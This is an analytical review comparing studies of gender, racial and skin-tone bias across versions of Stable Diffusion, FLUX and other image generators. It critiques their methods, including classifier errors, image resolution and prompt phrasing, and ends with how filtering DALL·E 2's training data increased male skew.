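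Sensitivity to phrasing is the standard deviation of men's share across the five phrasings of a prompt. A standard deviation of 13.3 points means that an occupation averaging half men would typically range from about 37% to 63%, depending on the wording. Some of this variation is sampling noise, which at 20 images per phrasing produces a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation and 5 for one that is 95% male. That noise should affect all four versions about equally, so it does not account for the increase. A test with a single phrasing is more likely to give a misleading result for version 3 than for version 1.5.

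### Problems with the test

Gupta and Brown generated every Stable Diffusion image at 512 × 512 pixels on a consumer graphics card. Version 1.5 and the base variant of 2.1 they used are designed for that size, but XL and 3 Medium are designed for about 1024 × 1024, which is four times the area. The finding that bias peaked in XL and then receded depends on the results from XL and 3 Medium.

Small pictures from XL often have distorted or badly cropped figures, and a classifier has to label those faces too. Requesting 512 pixels may also affect the results more directly. XL's training included each image's original size, so the request may steer the model towards whatever the small images in its training data looked like. Nobody has published the same audit at both sizes, which would show how much resolution matters.

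The label check was also limited. One of the two authors checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on the gender of 48. A sample that small is compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and it covers fewer than one image for each of the 80 combinations of occupation and version. The researchers also set DeepFace to return a label even when it finds no face, so their statement that every image contained a face is weak evidence. Correcting errors of this size would not turn the 97% male programmers into a balanced group, but it could change the results for jobs near an even split, where version 3 seems to have improved.

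The workforce figures are rough for some jobs. The 46% reference for "cleaner" combines janitors (29% women) with housekeepers (89% women), and "scientist" covers both physicists and psychologists. The text also lists teachers and social workers among the jobs with a male majority in all four versions, although Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's figure for both is 45%.

A side comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is too small to support a conclusion. It covers five occupations, with one phrasing and 20 images for each, so each occupation's share has a margin of error of about 20 points. Gupta and Brown report 68.5% men for GPT-image-1, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions, but 100 images cannot yield 68.5%, and the five occupation figures average 70%. GPT-image-1 also produced its images at 1024 pixels. The researchers call the comparison exploratory and the practical difference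 modest.

### The deployment gap

Gupta and Brown use the term "deployment gap" for cases where a widely used version is more biased than both its predecessor and its successor. Their example is XL. An improvement in version 3 doesn't help people who still use XL, and they may not know they have a reason to switch. The skew in the pictures people see depends on which versions are in use, and the newest version may produce only a small share of those pictures.

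They give no usage figures, but XL was among the five most-liked open text-to-image models on Hugging Face in August 2025, two years after its release. *T2IBias* (Sufian, Distante and colleagues, 2025) used that month's ranking to choose models for an audit. Likes accumulate over time, so they show past popularity better than current use.

The size of the gap is less certain. XL's share of men is only about 4 points above that of the two earlier versions, and the resolution problem could plausibly produce that difference. The 11-point drop from XL to 3 Medium is harder to explain that way. XL has no such gap for race, since its White share falls between those of 2.1 and 3 Medium.

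### Software engineers

Fadahunsi and colleagues, using the models' default settings, also found that gender bias peaked in XL. They generated images with versions 2.1, XL and 3 Medium of people doing 56 software tasks, from fixing bugs to writing emails. Half the prompts described "a person" doing the task and half "a software engineer". Each prompt produced 20 images, for a total of 1,120 per version and prompt style. The scores below are gaps between group shares, from 0 to 1.

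| Measure | 2.1 | XL | 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, "a person" | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Gender gap, "a software engineer" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ethnicity gap, "a person" | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Ethnicity gap, "a software engineer" | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

When the prompt included "software engineer", almost every picture showed a man in all three versions. Without that phrase, the gender gap widened from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to XL, then narrowed in the third version but stayed above its 2.1 level.

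These scores pool all the tasks, which hides some of the skew. Averaging the 56 task scores for "a person" gives higher values, 0.55 for version 2.1, 0.82 for XL and 0.71 for 3 Medium, but the versions stay in the same order. All the images showed the same gender in 2 tasks for version 2.1, 28 for XL and 20 for 3 Medium. Some task scores, such as 0.95, are impossible with 20 images that each have one of two labels, so either a few images had no gender label or the table contains errors.

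The task scores follow a similar pattern to the occupation scores. Version 3 improved most on general office work. The gap for "writes emails" fell from 1.00 in XL to 0.10, and the gap for "provides enhancements" fell from 1.00 to 0.20. For coding tasks, the gap mostly stayed at the maximum or rose to it. "Restructures code" went from 0.40 in version 2.1 to 0.80 in XL and 1.00 in 3 Medium, and "navigates code" went from 0.05 to 0.80 to 1.00 across the same versions.

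Version 3 has the lowest ethnicity bias scores of the three, but its bias also shifted to a different group. Versions 2.1 and XL mostly drew White software engineers, while version 3 leaned towards Asian ones. Fadahunsi and colleagues call this lean slight, but it seems larger judging by their own score. A gap of 0.69 between the largest and smallest groups means that the largest has at least 69% of the images. If that is right, at most 31% of version 3's software engineers were White, compared with at least 99% of XL's, and the total variation distance between the two versions' ethnicity distributions is at least 0.68.

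Black and Arab people stayed rare in images from every version, with both prompt styles. The improvement therefore comes from a different balance between White and Asian people, with little gain for anyone else. Fadahunsi and colleagues suggest that version 3's more varied training data could explain the change, though the sources of that data are undisclosed.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1

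Several of Stable Diffusion's original developers, including Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, later founded Black Forest Labs, which released FLUX.1 in August 2024. FLUX.1 is a separate product line, but many users moved to it from Stable Diffusion.

Porikli and Porikli (2025) compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*. They wrote prompts on 160 topics, including jobs, traits, emotions, family life and political beliefs, and generated about 16,000 images, which human annotators labelled. The table gives the shares of White people and of men for some of the prompt groups.

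| Prompts | White, 1.5 | White, FLUX.1 | Men, 1.5 | Men, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income jobs | 70% | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Low-income jobs | 43% | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| Positive traits | 79% | 98% | 37% | 68% |
| Negative traits | 81% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Positive actions | 76% | 75% | 53% | 53% |
| Negative actions | 50% | 80% | 87% | 68% |
| Positive emotions | 60% | 85% | 51% | 35% |
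| Negative emotions | 45% | 90% | 72% | 50% |

FLUX.1 showed more White people for seven of the eight groups. Men no longer dominated its pictures of negative emotions, but they went from a minority to a majority in its pictures of positive traits such as "smart" and "successful". In its pictures of people in well-paid jobs, the share of seniors rose from 16% to 52%.

Low-income jobs show how a stereotype can weaken while overall bias grows. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the White share was 27 points lower for low-income jobs than for high-income ones. In FLUX.1, it was 8 points lower. Among people shown in low-income jobs, the Latino share fell from 32% to 8% and the Black share from 17% to zero. FLUX.1 links poorly paid work with Latino people much less, but only because it shows White people in nearly every job. Over the study's six racial categories, MAD for low-income jobs rose from 0.14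 to 0.24, close to the maximum, and the total variation distance between the two models was about 0.45.

For "terrorist", the share of Middle Eastern people fell from 98% to 67%, and White people made up the rest.

The samples behind the FLUX.1 figures appear to be small. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 2 or 5, as they would be for groups of 50 or 20 images, although the study describes over 50 images for each topic. The rise from 43% to 88% White is still too large to be due to chance, but differences of 10 points or less may be. The text and tables also disagree in places, including on Porikli and Porikli's statement that both models showed over 90% Middle Eastern people for terrorists. Porikli and Porikli ran both models at 512 pixels, which suits version 1.5 better than FLUX.1.

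A larger study, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), supports the finding on race. It tested five models on 151 occupations in English and German, using 21,140 images. For English prompts, 86.8% of the faces from FLUX.1-dev, the openly downloadable development version, were White, compared with 67.7% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Both models use rectified flow and a transformer, so the new architecture alone can't explain why FLUX.1 shows so many White people.

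Changing the prompt language affected Stable Diffusion 3's results more than most version updates have. When Klassert and colleagues wrote the prompts in German, 96.7% of the faces it generated were White, almost 30 percentage points more than in English. They did not test older versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is unclear whether the effect is new.

Klassert and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3's mean absolute deviation (MAD) for gender, 0.381, with the 0.362 an earlier study found for a model it called "Stable Diffusion", which suggests no improvement. But the two studies used different prompts, and the score also depends on the number of images. If MAD is calculated for each prompt from four images, the number Klassert and colleagues generated, a perfectly balanced model will score about 0.19.

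### Stable Diffusion 3.5

Gupta and Brown left out version 3.5 because their hardware could not run it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) compared 3.5 Large with XL and four models from other developers. They generated images at 1024 × 1024 pixels and labelled all 15,000 by hand, which avoids both main problems in Gupta and Brown's study. Their prompts covered only five hospital jobs. They tested each job with five wordings, using either no adjective before "portrait" or one of "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral". The table shows men's average share of the images across the five wordings.

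| Job | XL | 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 93% | 92% | 73% |
| Hospital director | 82% | 85% | 17% |
| Paramedic | 63% | 67% | 9% |
| Surgeon | 97% | 92% | 23% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over the five jobs, the gender MAD barely changed between XL (0.370) and 3.5 Large (0.372), despite two generations of new architecture, captions and training data. When prompts had no adjective, 3.5 Large was slightly more skewed than XL, with men making up 99% of its hospital directors compared with 84% of XL's.

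FLUX.1-dev reverses the stereotype for three of the five jobs. Its surgeons were 77% women, while XL's were 97% men. Its MAD over all five is 0.348, so it is nearly as skewed as XL, but mostly towards women. This does not fit Porikli and Porikli's finding that 98% of the people in FLUX.1's pictures of high-income jobs, which include doctors, were men.

Adjectives in the prompt often mattered more than the model version. Asking for a "beautiful portrait" cut men's share of paramedics from 82% to 20% in XL and from 79% to 21% in 3.5 Large. "Corporate" raised men's share in some cases. The figure for paramedics in 3.5 Large is doubtful, though, because the listed 94 men and 16 women exceed the 100 images generated.

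Sufian and colleagues found more racial variety in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in those from XL. They generated 100 images for each of ten professions, and nine people of different backgrounds labelled them by majority vote. White people made up 60 to 85% of the images from 3.5, depending on the profession, and 76 to 95% of those from XL. Among the lawyers generated by 3.5, 27% were Black. XL did better on gender, particularly for doctors and journalists, so the update seems to have reduced racial bias but not gender bias. It isn't clear which variant of XL the researchers ran, because they call it "SDXL 1.1" and Stability AI's release was 1.0.

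The same audit included Qwen-Image, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In every profession except politician, 95 to 99% of the people it generated were East Asian; 98% of the politicians were White. A newer model from a different developer can replace a White default with an equally narrow East Asian one.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 looks worse when the reference is the US population. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 150 prompts that hint at race without naming it, such as an occupation, a place or a surname, and compared the results for each prompt with census data. The average total variation distance from the census was 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a faster variant of 3.5 Large, compared with 0.310 for FLUX.1 Schnell and 0.312 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast.

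The Turbo model showed too few White people and too many Asian people by this standard, including among chief executives and actors. Mucher and colleagues point out that its output is closer to the world's population, in which Asian people are much more common than in the United States. The skew towards Asian people matches version 3's lean towards Asian software engineers, but not the White majorities that Sufian and colleagues found in 3.5. That mismatch could come from differences between the variants or from the prompts, since the census study used prompts for pictures in the style of an ID photo.

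Turbo also had the widest range of skin tones of the three models, and its Black figures had much darker skin on average. But its faces were the most alike. Its pictures of "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" could look like the same individual, a similarity that counting racial groups would not reveal. All three models showed too few Black people. The team tested no earlier Stable Diffusion version, so the results don't show what changed with 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the racial labels and was unreliable for Hispanic people.

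### FLUX.2 and other recent models

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024 and concluded that general-purpose models are "becoming progressively less biased". But its prompts asked for 100 random objects, not people. It counted a model as biased if it left out the requested object, added things nobody had requested (such as a tree behind an apple) or kept adding the same things. A model could improve on all three measures without becoming less biased in how it depicts people.

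FLUX.2, the successor to FLUX.1, is included in two studies, but neither examines who appears in images by default. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) audits five models for stereotypes about possessions, testing how pictures of objects such as cars and laptops change when the prompt mentions an age, gender or ethnicity.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) compared the attractiveness of faces that 27 generators produced for different groups. The generators included Stable Diffusion versions from 1.5 to 3.5, two variants of FLUX.1 and three of FLUX.2. The prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and a job, and software trained on human ratings scored the faces.

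In every generator, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, faces requested as White scored higher on both main measures than faces requested as Black or Nigerian. Scoring software can itself favour White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran it on photographs of real people. The gap between White and Black faces on the two measures was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the real photographs, and 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images.

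## Why do studies of the same versions disagree?

Studies of the same Stable Diffusion versions disagree partly because of measurement errors and partly because researchers count different things as bias. They have compared versions by the gender of the people shown, their skin tone, unrequested objects and the variety of settings. A version can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

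### Are the nurses all women?

Some studies disagree even when they measure the same quantity. Wu and colleagues found only women in the three versions where they tested nurses (1.5, 2.1 and XL). Gupta and Brown found that men made up 35% of the nurses in version 1.5, 41% in 2.1 and 40% in XL. If 35% of version 1.5's nurses were men, the chance of finding none in a sample of about 50 would be less than one in 100 million.

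Other evidence favours the all-female result, at least for XL. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 99.3% of 10,000 XL images of nurses showed women, and Vandewiele and colleagues, who labelled their images by hand, found no men. But both teams asked for headshots or portraits, while three of Gupta and Brown's five phrasings describe work: "a professional photograph of a nurse at work", "a realistic image of a nurse in a workplace setting" and "a person working as a nurse". Those prompts might produce more men.

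For phrasing to explain the disagreement, the prompts for people at work would have to produce many more men than the other two, "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", which are close to what Wu and colleagues used. If those two produced only women, all 35 men in version 1.5 came from the 60 images of people at work, so that group would be 58% male, compared with 67% in XL. The standard deviation between phrasings would then be about 29 points for version 1.5 and 33 points for XL, roughly three times the averages that Gupta and Brown report across all occupations. Phrasing alone is a possible explanation, because jobs mostly held by women did vary more with phrasing than other jobs, but it is an unlikely one.

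Image settings explain even less of the disagreement. Gupta and Brown's small image size was a problem for XL but not for version 1.5, and the studies disagree almost as much about version 1.5. Wu and colleagues don't report their image size or guidance weight, so the settings may still have differed.

The choice of classifier is a more likely explanation. Gupta and Brown used only DeepFace, while Wu and colleagues used FairFace, a second classifier and human checks. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested DeepFace and FairFace on 40,000 generated images. FairFace labelled gender correctly in 99.2% of them and DeepFace in 81.3%. On 739 photographs of real people, the figures were 97.0% and 81.5%.

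DeepFace seems especially poor at recognising women. In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), its score for women's faces was 67.5% in a set labelled attractive and 21.2% in a set labelled unattractive. Its error rate for Black women in the unattractive set was 85.9%. DeepFace has only two gender labels, so it labels every woman it misclassifies as a man.

Errors of this kind could account for the nurses. Suppose half of the 40,000 generated images showed women and nearly all of DeepFace's mistakes fell on them. It would then have labelled about 37% of the women as men, close to the share of male nurses that Gupta and Brown report. The split is hypothetical, but the results for other jobs fit the same pattern. The two teams agree closely on firefighters, with 94 to 98% men in one study and 98 to 100% in the other, and on programmers or software developers. A classifier that often mistakes women for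 men, and seldom the reverse, would do little harm in jobs where almost everyone is a man. (Pilots fit less well, because Gupta and Brown found fewer men in 2.1 and XL than Wu and colleagues did.)

However, in Gupta and Brown's manual check, DeepFace was wrong about only two of 50 images. If it mislabelled 37% of women in every job, we would expect about seven errors, and the chance of two or fewer would be only about 2%. The errors may therefore be concentrated in certain pictures. In images of nurses at work, the face is often small, and DeepFace returned a label even when it found no face. Prompt phrasing and classifier errors could together have produced the male nurses.

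Hand-labelling the nurse images would show which result is right. Gupta and Brown did not release the images, but they published their code and generation settings, so other researchers could recreate the set. Until someone recreates and labels it, the all-female result is more credible, and Gupta and Brown's figures for men in other historically female jobs are probably too high as well.

Their comparison between versions is less vulnerable to DeepFace's errors. If nearly all the nurses were women, any change in their reported gender would reflect a change in those errors. The reported share of men among nurses stayed between 40 and 42% from version 2.1 to 3 Medium, so there is no sign that version 3's lower overall share of men came from better labelling, although errors in other jobs could have changed.

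### Skin tone across 93 stigmatised identities

Wilson and colleagues used skin colour to study how versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL depict people with stigmatised identities, meaning traits for which a society devalues people. They took 93 identities from a psychological taxonomy. These include diseases, disabilities, mental illnesses, drug use, religions, sexualities and seven racial or ethnic identities, as well as circumstances such as being homeless, having a criminal record or being "working class or poor".

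A typical prompt was for a front-facing colour photo of "a person who has psoriasis". One other prompt included no stigma. The team generated 50 images per prompt with each version at its default image size, or 14,100 in all.

They recorded three properties of the skin in each picture. The first is lightness, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. They counted anything above 60 as light. The second is the hue angle,

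h* = arctan(b*/a*)

where a* measures red against green and b* measures yellow against blue. A larger angle means yellower skin, and the dividing line between reddish and yellowish is 55 degrees. To get one value per image, they grouped similar skin colours and averaged the three largest groups.

The third property is perceived colour difference, ΔE, which estimates how different two colours look to a person. Identical colours score 0 and black against white scores 100. For facial skin, earlier researchers had found differences below 5 very hard to see. Wilson and colleagues calculated the average skin colour c̄ for each prompt and then measured variety as

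variety = (1/n) × Σ ΔE(cᵢ, c̄)

where cᵢ is the skin colour in image i and n is the number of images. A low value means that the people generated for a prompt have nearly the same skin tone.

| Prompts | Lightness, 1.5 | Lightness, 2.1 | Lightness, XL | Variety, 1.5 | Variety, 2.1 | Variety, XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
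| No stigma named | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| Diseases (20 identities) | 66.5 | 59.4 | 59.1 | 7.94 | 8.03 | 3.93 |
| Religions (4) | 66.6 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 7.58 | 9.50 | 5.10 |
| Races and ethnicities (7) | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| Working class or poor (1) | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 8.58 | 5.21 | 6.57 |

From version 1.5 to XL, the skin of stigmatised people in the generated images became 13.5% darker on average. It also became yellower, with the hue angle rising from 41.7 to 51.6 degrees. Most of the darkening came with version 2.1, and all of the loss of variety came with XL.

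In XL, about two thirds of the images of stigmatised people differed from their prompt's average by less than 5, compared with under a third in the earlier versions. The exact share is uncertain because Wilson and colleagues give 66.9%, but the increases they report imply 68.9%. They also state in their abstract that 60.29% of stigmatised identities had less variety than the no-stigma images in XL, but that figure is for 2.1. The figure for XL is 64.82%.

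### Progress or stereotyping?

These results can be read as progress because earlier versions defaulted to light skin. The comparison photographs of real people also skew toward light skin, so a model that shows more dark and yellow skin tones could be correcting a common fault. Wilson and colleagues call the move away from light skin encouraging.

They also consider it stereotyping, because the prompts name traits that people look down on. People face discrimination for having darker or yellower skin, so a model that depicts people with addictions or criminal records this way links one stigma to another.

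Between versions 1.5 and 2.1, skin tone in images from the prompt that names no stigma darkened by 8.7 points, slightly more than the average for prompts that name one. The model's default skin tone therefore seems to have changed, with no sign of a stronger link between stigma and dark skin.

The update to XL, by contrast, darkened some groups much more than others. Images of a person with no stated stigma stayed at about 58, and images of people with diseases or disabilities did not darken by a statistically significant amount. But images darkened by 5.8 points when the prompt gave a racial or ethnic identity and by 5.1 when it gave a religion. Images of Black people darkened by 13.2 points, from 45.9 to 32.7, while the average for all stigmatised identities fell by about 2. This uneven darkening is much better evidence of stereotyping than the overall average. Black people have a wide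 range of skin tones, and XL moved its images of them towards the darkest part of that range.

Wilson and colleagues write that the extent of this darkening is unique to Black people, but their figures include a larger drop for "working class or poor", from 52.9 in version 2.1 to 38.1 in XL. This prompt names no race, yet the people it produced in XL were darker on average than those generated for the seven racial and ethnic identities.

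Wu and colleagues found that XL mostly drew poor people as Asian, while AlDahoul and colleagues found that it mostly drew them as Black. The average skin lightness of 38.1 for poor people fits AlDahoul's finding better, although skin tone cannot establish race.

XL's darker average counts as less progress because its skin tones also became less varied. The standard deviation of lightness fell from 10.9 in version 1.5 to 8.2 in XL. If lightness roughly follows a bell curve, about 95% of version 1.5's images fell between 45 and 88, and about 95% of XL's between 41 and 74. The dark end of the range moved by about 3 points and the light end by about 15, so XL lost a lot of light skin tones and gained few dark ones. Its lightness also varied 19 to 32% less than that of the three collections of real faces.

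Images of the person with no stated stigma also became more uniform. Their variety fell by 43% between 2.1 and XL, compared with 46% for the stigmatised identities. Wilson and colleagues argue that skin tones became particularly uniform for racial and ethnic identities. Images of those identities were less varied than the no-stigma images in both earlier versions, but slightly more varied in XL (5.04 versus 4.79).

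Versions 2.1 and XL also depicted multiracial people with dark skin on average. Most multiracial people in the United States identify as White and something else, so one would expect a wider range of skin tones. Hypodescent is sociologists' term for assigning people of mixed background to the lower-status group, and earlier researchers had found the same pattern in the text encoder CLIP.

Lighting could explain part of the darkening, since a version that tends to produce moodier pictures may make skin look darker even when the prompt specifies daylight. A general change in lighting would fit the first update, where skin darkened by similar amounts across all groups. It explains the second update poorly, unless XL lights Black and poor people differently. Wilson and colleagues also point out that their skin-finding software, trained on photographs of celebrities, may work less well on generated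 images.

All of this is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the amount of racial bias hardly changed from 1.5 to XL, because skin tones can darken or become more uniform within every racial group while the groups' shares stay the same.

### One hundred objects

Vice and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models are becoming less biased. They generated three images of each of their 100 objects with each of the 103 models, or 300 images per model. They wanted to measure a model's general tendency to depart from a request, and they regard social bias as one example of that tendency.

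Software captioned each image and extracted the objects mentioned in the caption. The first measure, Jaccard hallucination, compares them with the objects in the prompt. For N images,

H_J = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |Xᵢ ∩ Yᵢ| / |Xᵢ ∪ Yᵢ|)

where Xᵢ is the set of requested objects and Yᵢ the set of objects found in the image. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture shows an apple, a table and a bowl, two of the three objects match and the score is 0.33. A missing apple would raise the score too.

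The second measure, distribution bias, covers only the objects a model adds without being asked. Vice and colleagues counted how often each of these objects appeared, ranked them from most to least common, rescaled the counts to run from 1 to 0, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. If a model adds four kinds of object 10, 1, 1 and 1 times, the rescaled counts are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the area is 0.5. With counts of 10, 9, 8 and 1, the area is about 2.2. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means less bias, because the additions are more varied.

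The third measure is the miss rate, M_G, the share of images in which an image classifier fails to recognise the requested object. The combined score is

B_log = −[ln(B_D) + ln(1 − H_J) + ln(1 − M_G)]

where B_D is distribution bias. A higher combined score, meaning one that is less negative, indicates more bias.

| Version | Distribution bias (higher is better) | Hallucination (lower is better) | Miss rate | Combined score (lower is better) |
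|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 11.73 | 0.562 | 0% | −1.636 |
| 1.5 | 9.64 | 0.536 | 0% | −1.498 |
| 1.5, second upload | 9.56 | 0.558 | 0% | −1.440 |
| 2.1 | 11.80 | 0.535 | 1% | −1.692 |
| XL | 8.65 | 0.508 | 0% | −1.449 |
| 3.5 Large | 11.58 | 0.494 | 0% | −1.768 |
| 3.5 Medium | 14.05 | 0.505 | 0% | −1.939 |

By this score, XL is more biased than version 1.4, even though it came out almost a year later. XL followed the prompts more closely and hallucinated less, but the things it added were more repetitive. The score is too rough to rank XL against version 1.5, because the two uploads of 1.5 scored 0.058 apart and XL falls between them.

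Vice and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5. They write that hallucination and distribution bias improve with each upgrade, but distribution bias is slightly worse in 3.5 Large than in 1.4. They leave XL out of that comparison, and because they classify it as a photo-realism model, they also leave it out of the trend for general-purpose models.

Vice and colleagues also date version 1.5 too late. The model came out in October 2022, but they use the dates when the two copies they tested were uploaded, September 2024 and March 2024. Both copies scored worse than the average general-purpose model, so the late dates make the trend look less favourable than it should. Correcting them probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

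Since the conclusion is about objects, it doesn't contradict the findings that gender bias increased up to XL. Better captions and text encoders could plausibly reduce stray objects without changing who appears in images of an occupation.

### Missing interpretations

A second general measure gives almost the opposite ranking. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) found Stable Diffusion 1.4 the least biased of four models, followed by 2.1, 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, the fast variant of FLUX.1. It did not test XL. It counts a model as biased if its images leave out reasonable interpretations of a prompt, whether or not they concern demographics.

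Their method searches for prompts that reveal such gaps. A language model writes 15 short prompts, the image model draws 15 pictures for each, and the program scores the results. It keeps the five most biased prompts, has the language model write two altered versions of each, adds five new random prompts, and repeats. The team ran 50 searches per model, then tested every model on the prompts found for all four.

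To score a prompt, the language model first writes 15 more specific variations of it. "A photo of a doctor" might become "a photo of a female doctor" or "a photo of a doctor in a clinic". CLIP then estimates the similarity S_ij between variation i and image j, and the score is

bias = ½ × (Q{max_j S_ij} + Q{max_i S_ij}) / mean(S)

The first term in the brackets takes the best-matching image for each variation, and the second takes the best-matching variation for each image. Q picks the fourth-lowest of the 15 values in each term, so a few poor matches don't determine the result. If all the images look alike, the best matches are hardly better than the average match and the score is close to 1. A lower score therefore means more bias, the reverse of Vice and colleagues' scale.

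Cohen and colleagues checked the score in several ways. They used it to rank 40 professions based on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with variations that named only gender and race. This ranking correlated at 0.72 with a ranking by gender imbalance in the US workforce. In a survey with 1,200 responses, differences in the score correlated at 0.71 with people's judgements of which set of images was less biased. Raising the guidance weight, which reduces variety, made all three Stable Diffusion versions score as more biased.

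The general ranking still has little to do with demographics. Most of the missing interpretations concerned settings, followed by nature. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass, and version 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. In the published list of 15 variations for "a photo of a doctor", only two mention gender and none mentions race. The rest concern clothing, equipment, activities and surroundings. A model could draw only male doctors and still score well if it varied their surroundings enough.

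Some individual results concern people. FLUX.1 Schnell drew no women among 15 doctors, while each of the three Stable Diffusion versions drew at least one. "A photo of a nurse" produced mostly women in all three models for which Cohen and colleagues show results, including Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gupta and Brown used this exact prompt, among others, so their figure of 41% male nurses for that version is harder to explain by wording.

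The differences between models are also small. In a separate set of ten searches per model, the most biased prompts scored an average of 1.0174 for both versions 1.4 and 2.1, 1.0155 for version 3, and 1.0143 for FLUX.1 Schnell. These averages support the newer models' lower rank but do not separate 1.4 from 2.1.

Vice and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues can both be right because their measures favour different behaviour. Suppose a model produces the same red apple on a blank background whenever the prompt is "an apple". It would get a perfect hallucination score from Vice and colleagues because the picture contains only what the user asked for, but Cohen and colleagues would score it as highly biased because it never produces a green apple, an orchard or a fruit bowl. Developers have worked to make newer versions follow prompts more closely. If that also makes the pictures more alike,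 the same update will look better on the first measure and worse on the second.

### Biases proposed by a language model

OpenBias, published by D'Incà and colleagues in 2024, also avoids a fixed list of biases, but its categories are more recognisable. A language model reads captions of real pictures and proposes possible biases for each, such as a person's gender or age, along with a question and possible answers. A second model answers the questions about the generated images, and the program combines the answers across related captions. Bias here means that one answer is much more common than the others.

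Wilson and colleagues cite D'Incà and colleagues for the finding that XL amplifies bias compared with earlier releases. The occupation studies also found an increase, but the biases proposed in D'Incà and colleagues' work can include objects and activities as well as demographics, so a general result for XL does not measure gender or race alone.

Cohen and colleagues criticise OpenBias for asking about details that the images don't show. For the caption "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", it proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but some models drew only the hot dog. They also found that OpenBias's gender ranking of professions correlated with workforce data at 0.64, compared with 0.72 for their own score. That difference is modest, is based on 40 professions, and was reported by the developers of the rival method.

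### The findings side by side

The table puts these results beside those of the earlier comparisons. "More bias" follows each study's own definition.

| Study | Quantity measured | Versions | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues | Women's share and visual variety across professions | 1.4, 2 | More bias |
| Wu and colleagues | Distance from equal gender shares, ten occupations | 1.5, 2.1, XL | More bias with each version |
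| Wu and colleagues | Racial groups associated with negative traits | 1.5, 2.1, XL | Similar amount of bias, but some stereotypes shifted to other groups |
| Gupta and Brown | Distance from equal gender shares, 20 occupations | 1.5, 2.1, XL, 3 Medium | More bias up to XL, then back to about the level of 1.5 |
| Fadahunsi and colleagues | Gender gap for "a person" doing software tasks | 2.1, XL, 3 Medium | More bias in XL, then a partial recovery |
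| Vandewiele and colleagues | Distance from equal gender shares, five hospital jobs | XL, 3.5 Large | Almost no change |
| Wilson and colleagues | Average skin lightness, 93 stigmatised identities | 1.5, 2.1, XL | Darker with each version, which can mean a less light-skinned default or stronger stereotypes |
| Wilson and colleagues | Variety of skin tones within each prompt | 1.5, 2.1, XL | Little change in 2.1, then much less variety in XL |
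| D'Incà and colleagues | Uneven answers to questions proposed by a language model | XL and earlier releases | More bias in XL |
| Vice and colleagues | Added, missing or repeated objects | 1.4, 1.5, 2.1, XL, 3.5 | No steady trend up to XL, then less bias in 3.5 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Interpretations missing from the images, mostly settings | 1.4, 2.1, 3, FLUX.1 Schnell | More bias with each newer model |

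## Can filtering, enlarging or replacing training data create a new bias?

Filtering training data can create or strengthen a bias. OpenAI measured this effect in its data and in a model trained on that data, and corrected most of it by giving some images more weight. Enlarging a dataset has changed how models label people's faces, but the direction of the change varied by model. Mixing generated images into training data has not consistently increased bias. Few of these tests involved image generators, so conclusions about Stable Diffusion are mostly inference.

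### How a filter for sexual images removed women

Before training DALL·E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from a collection of several hundred million captioned images. It gathered a few hundred examples of each category, trained classifiers on them, and had people label more images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It then set the cut-off to catch nearly every unwanted image, accepting that many harmless ones would be removed too. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

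To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. Since only the data differed, the filter probably caused the increase. No comparison of Stable Diffusion versions isolates a data change this well. However, OpenAI doesn't report how many images it generated or the exact share of men.

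OpenAI then looked for the same effect in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so that even an accurate filter would remove more women. The classifiers may also have been biased, and more likely to mistake a harmless picture for a sexual one if it showed a woman.

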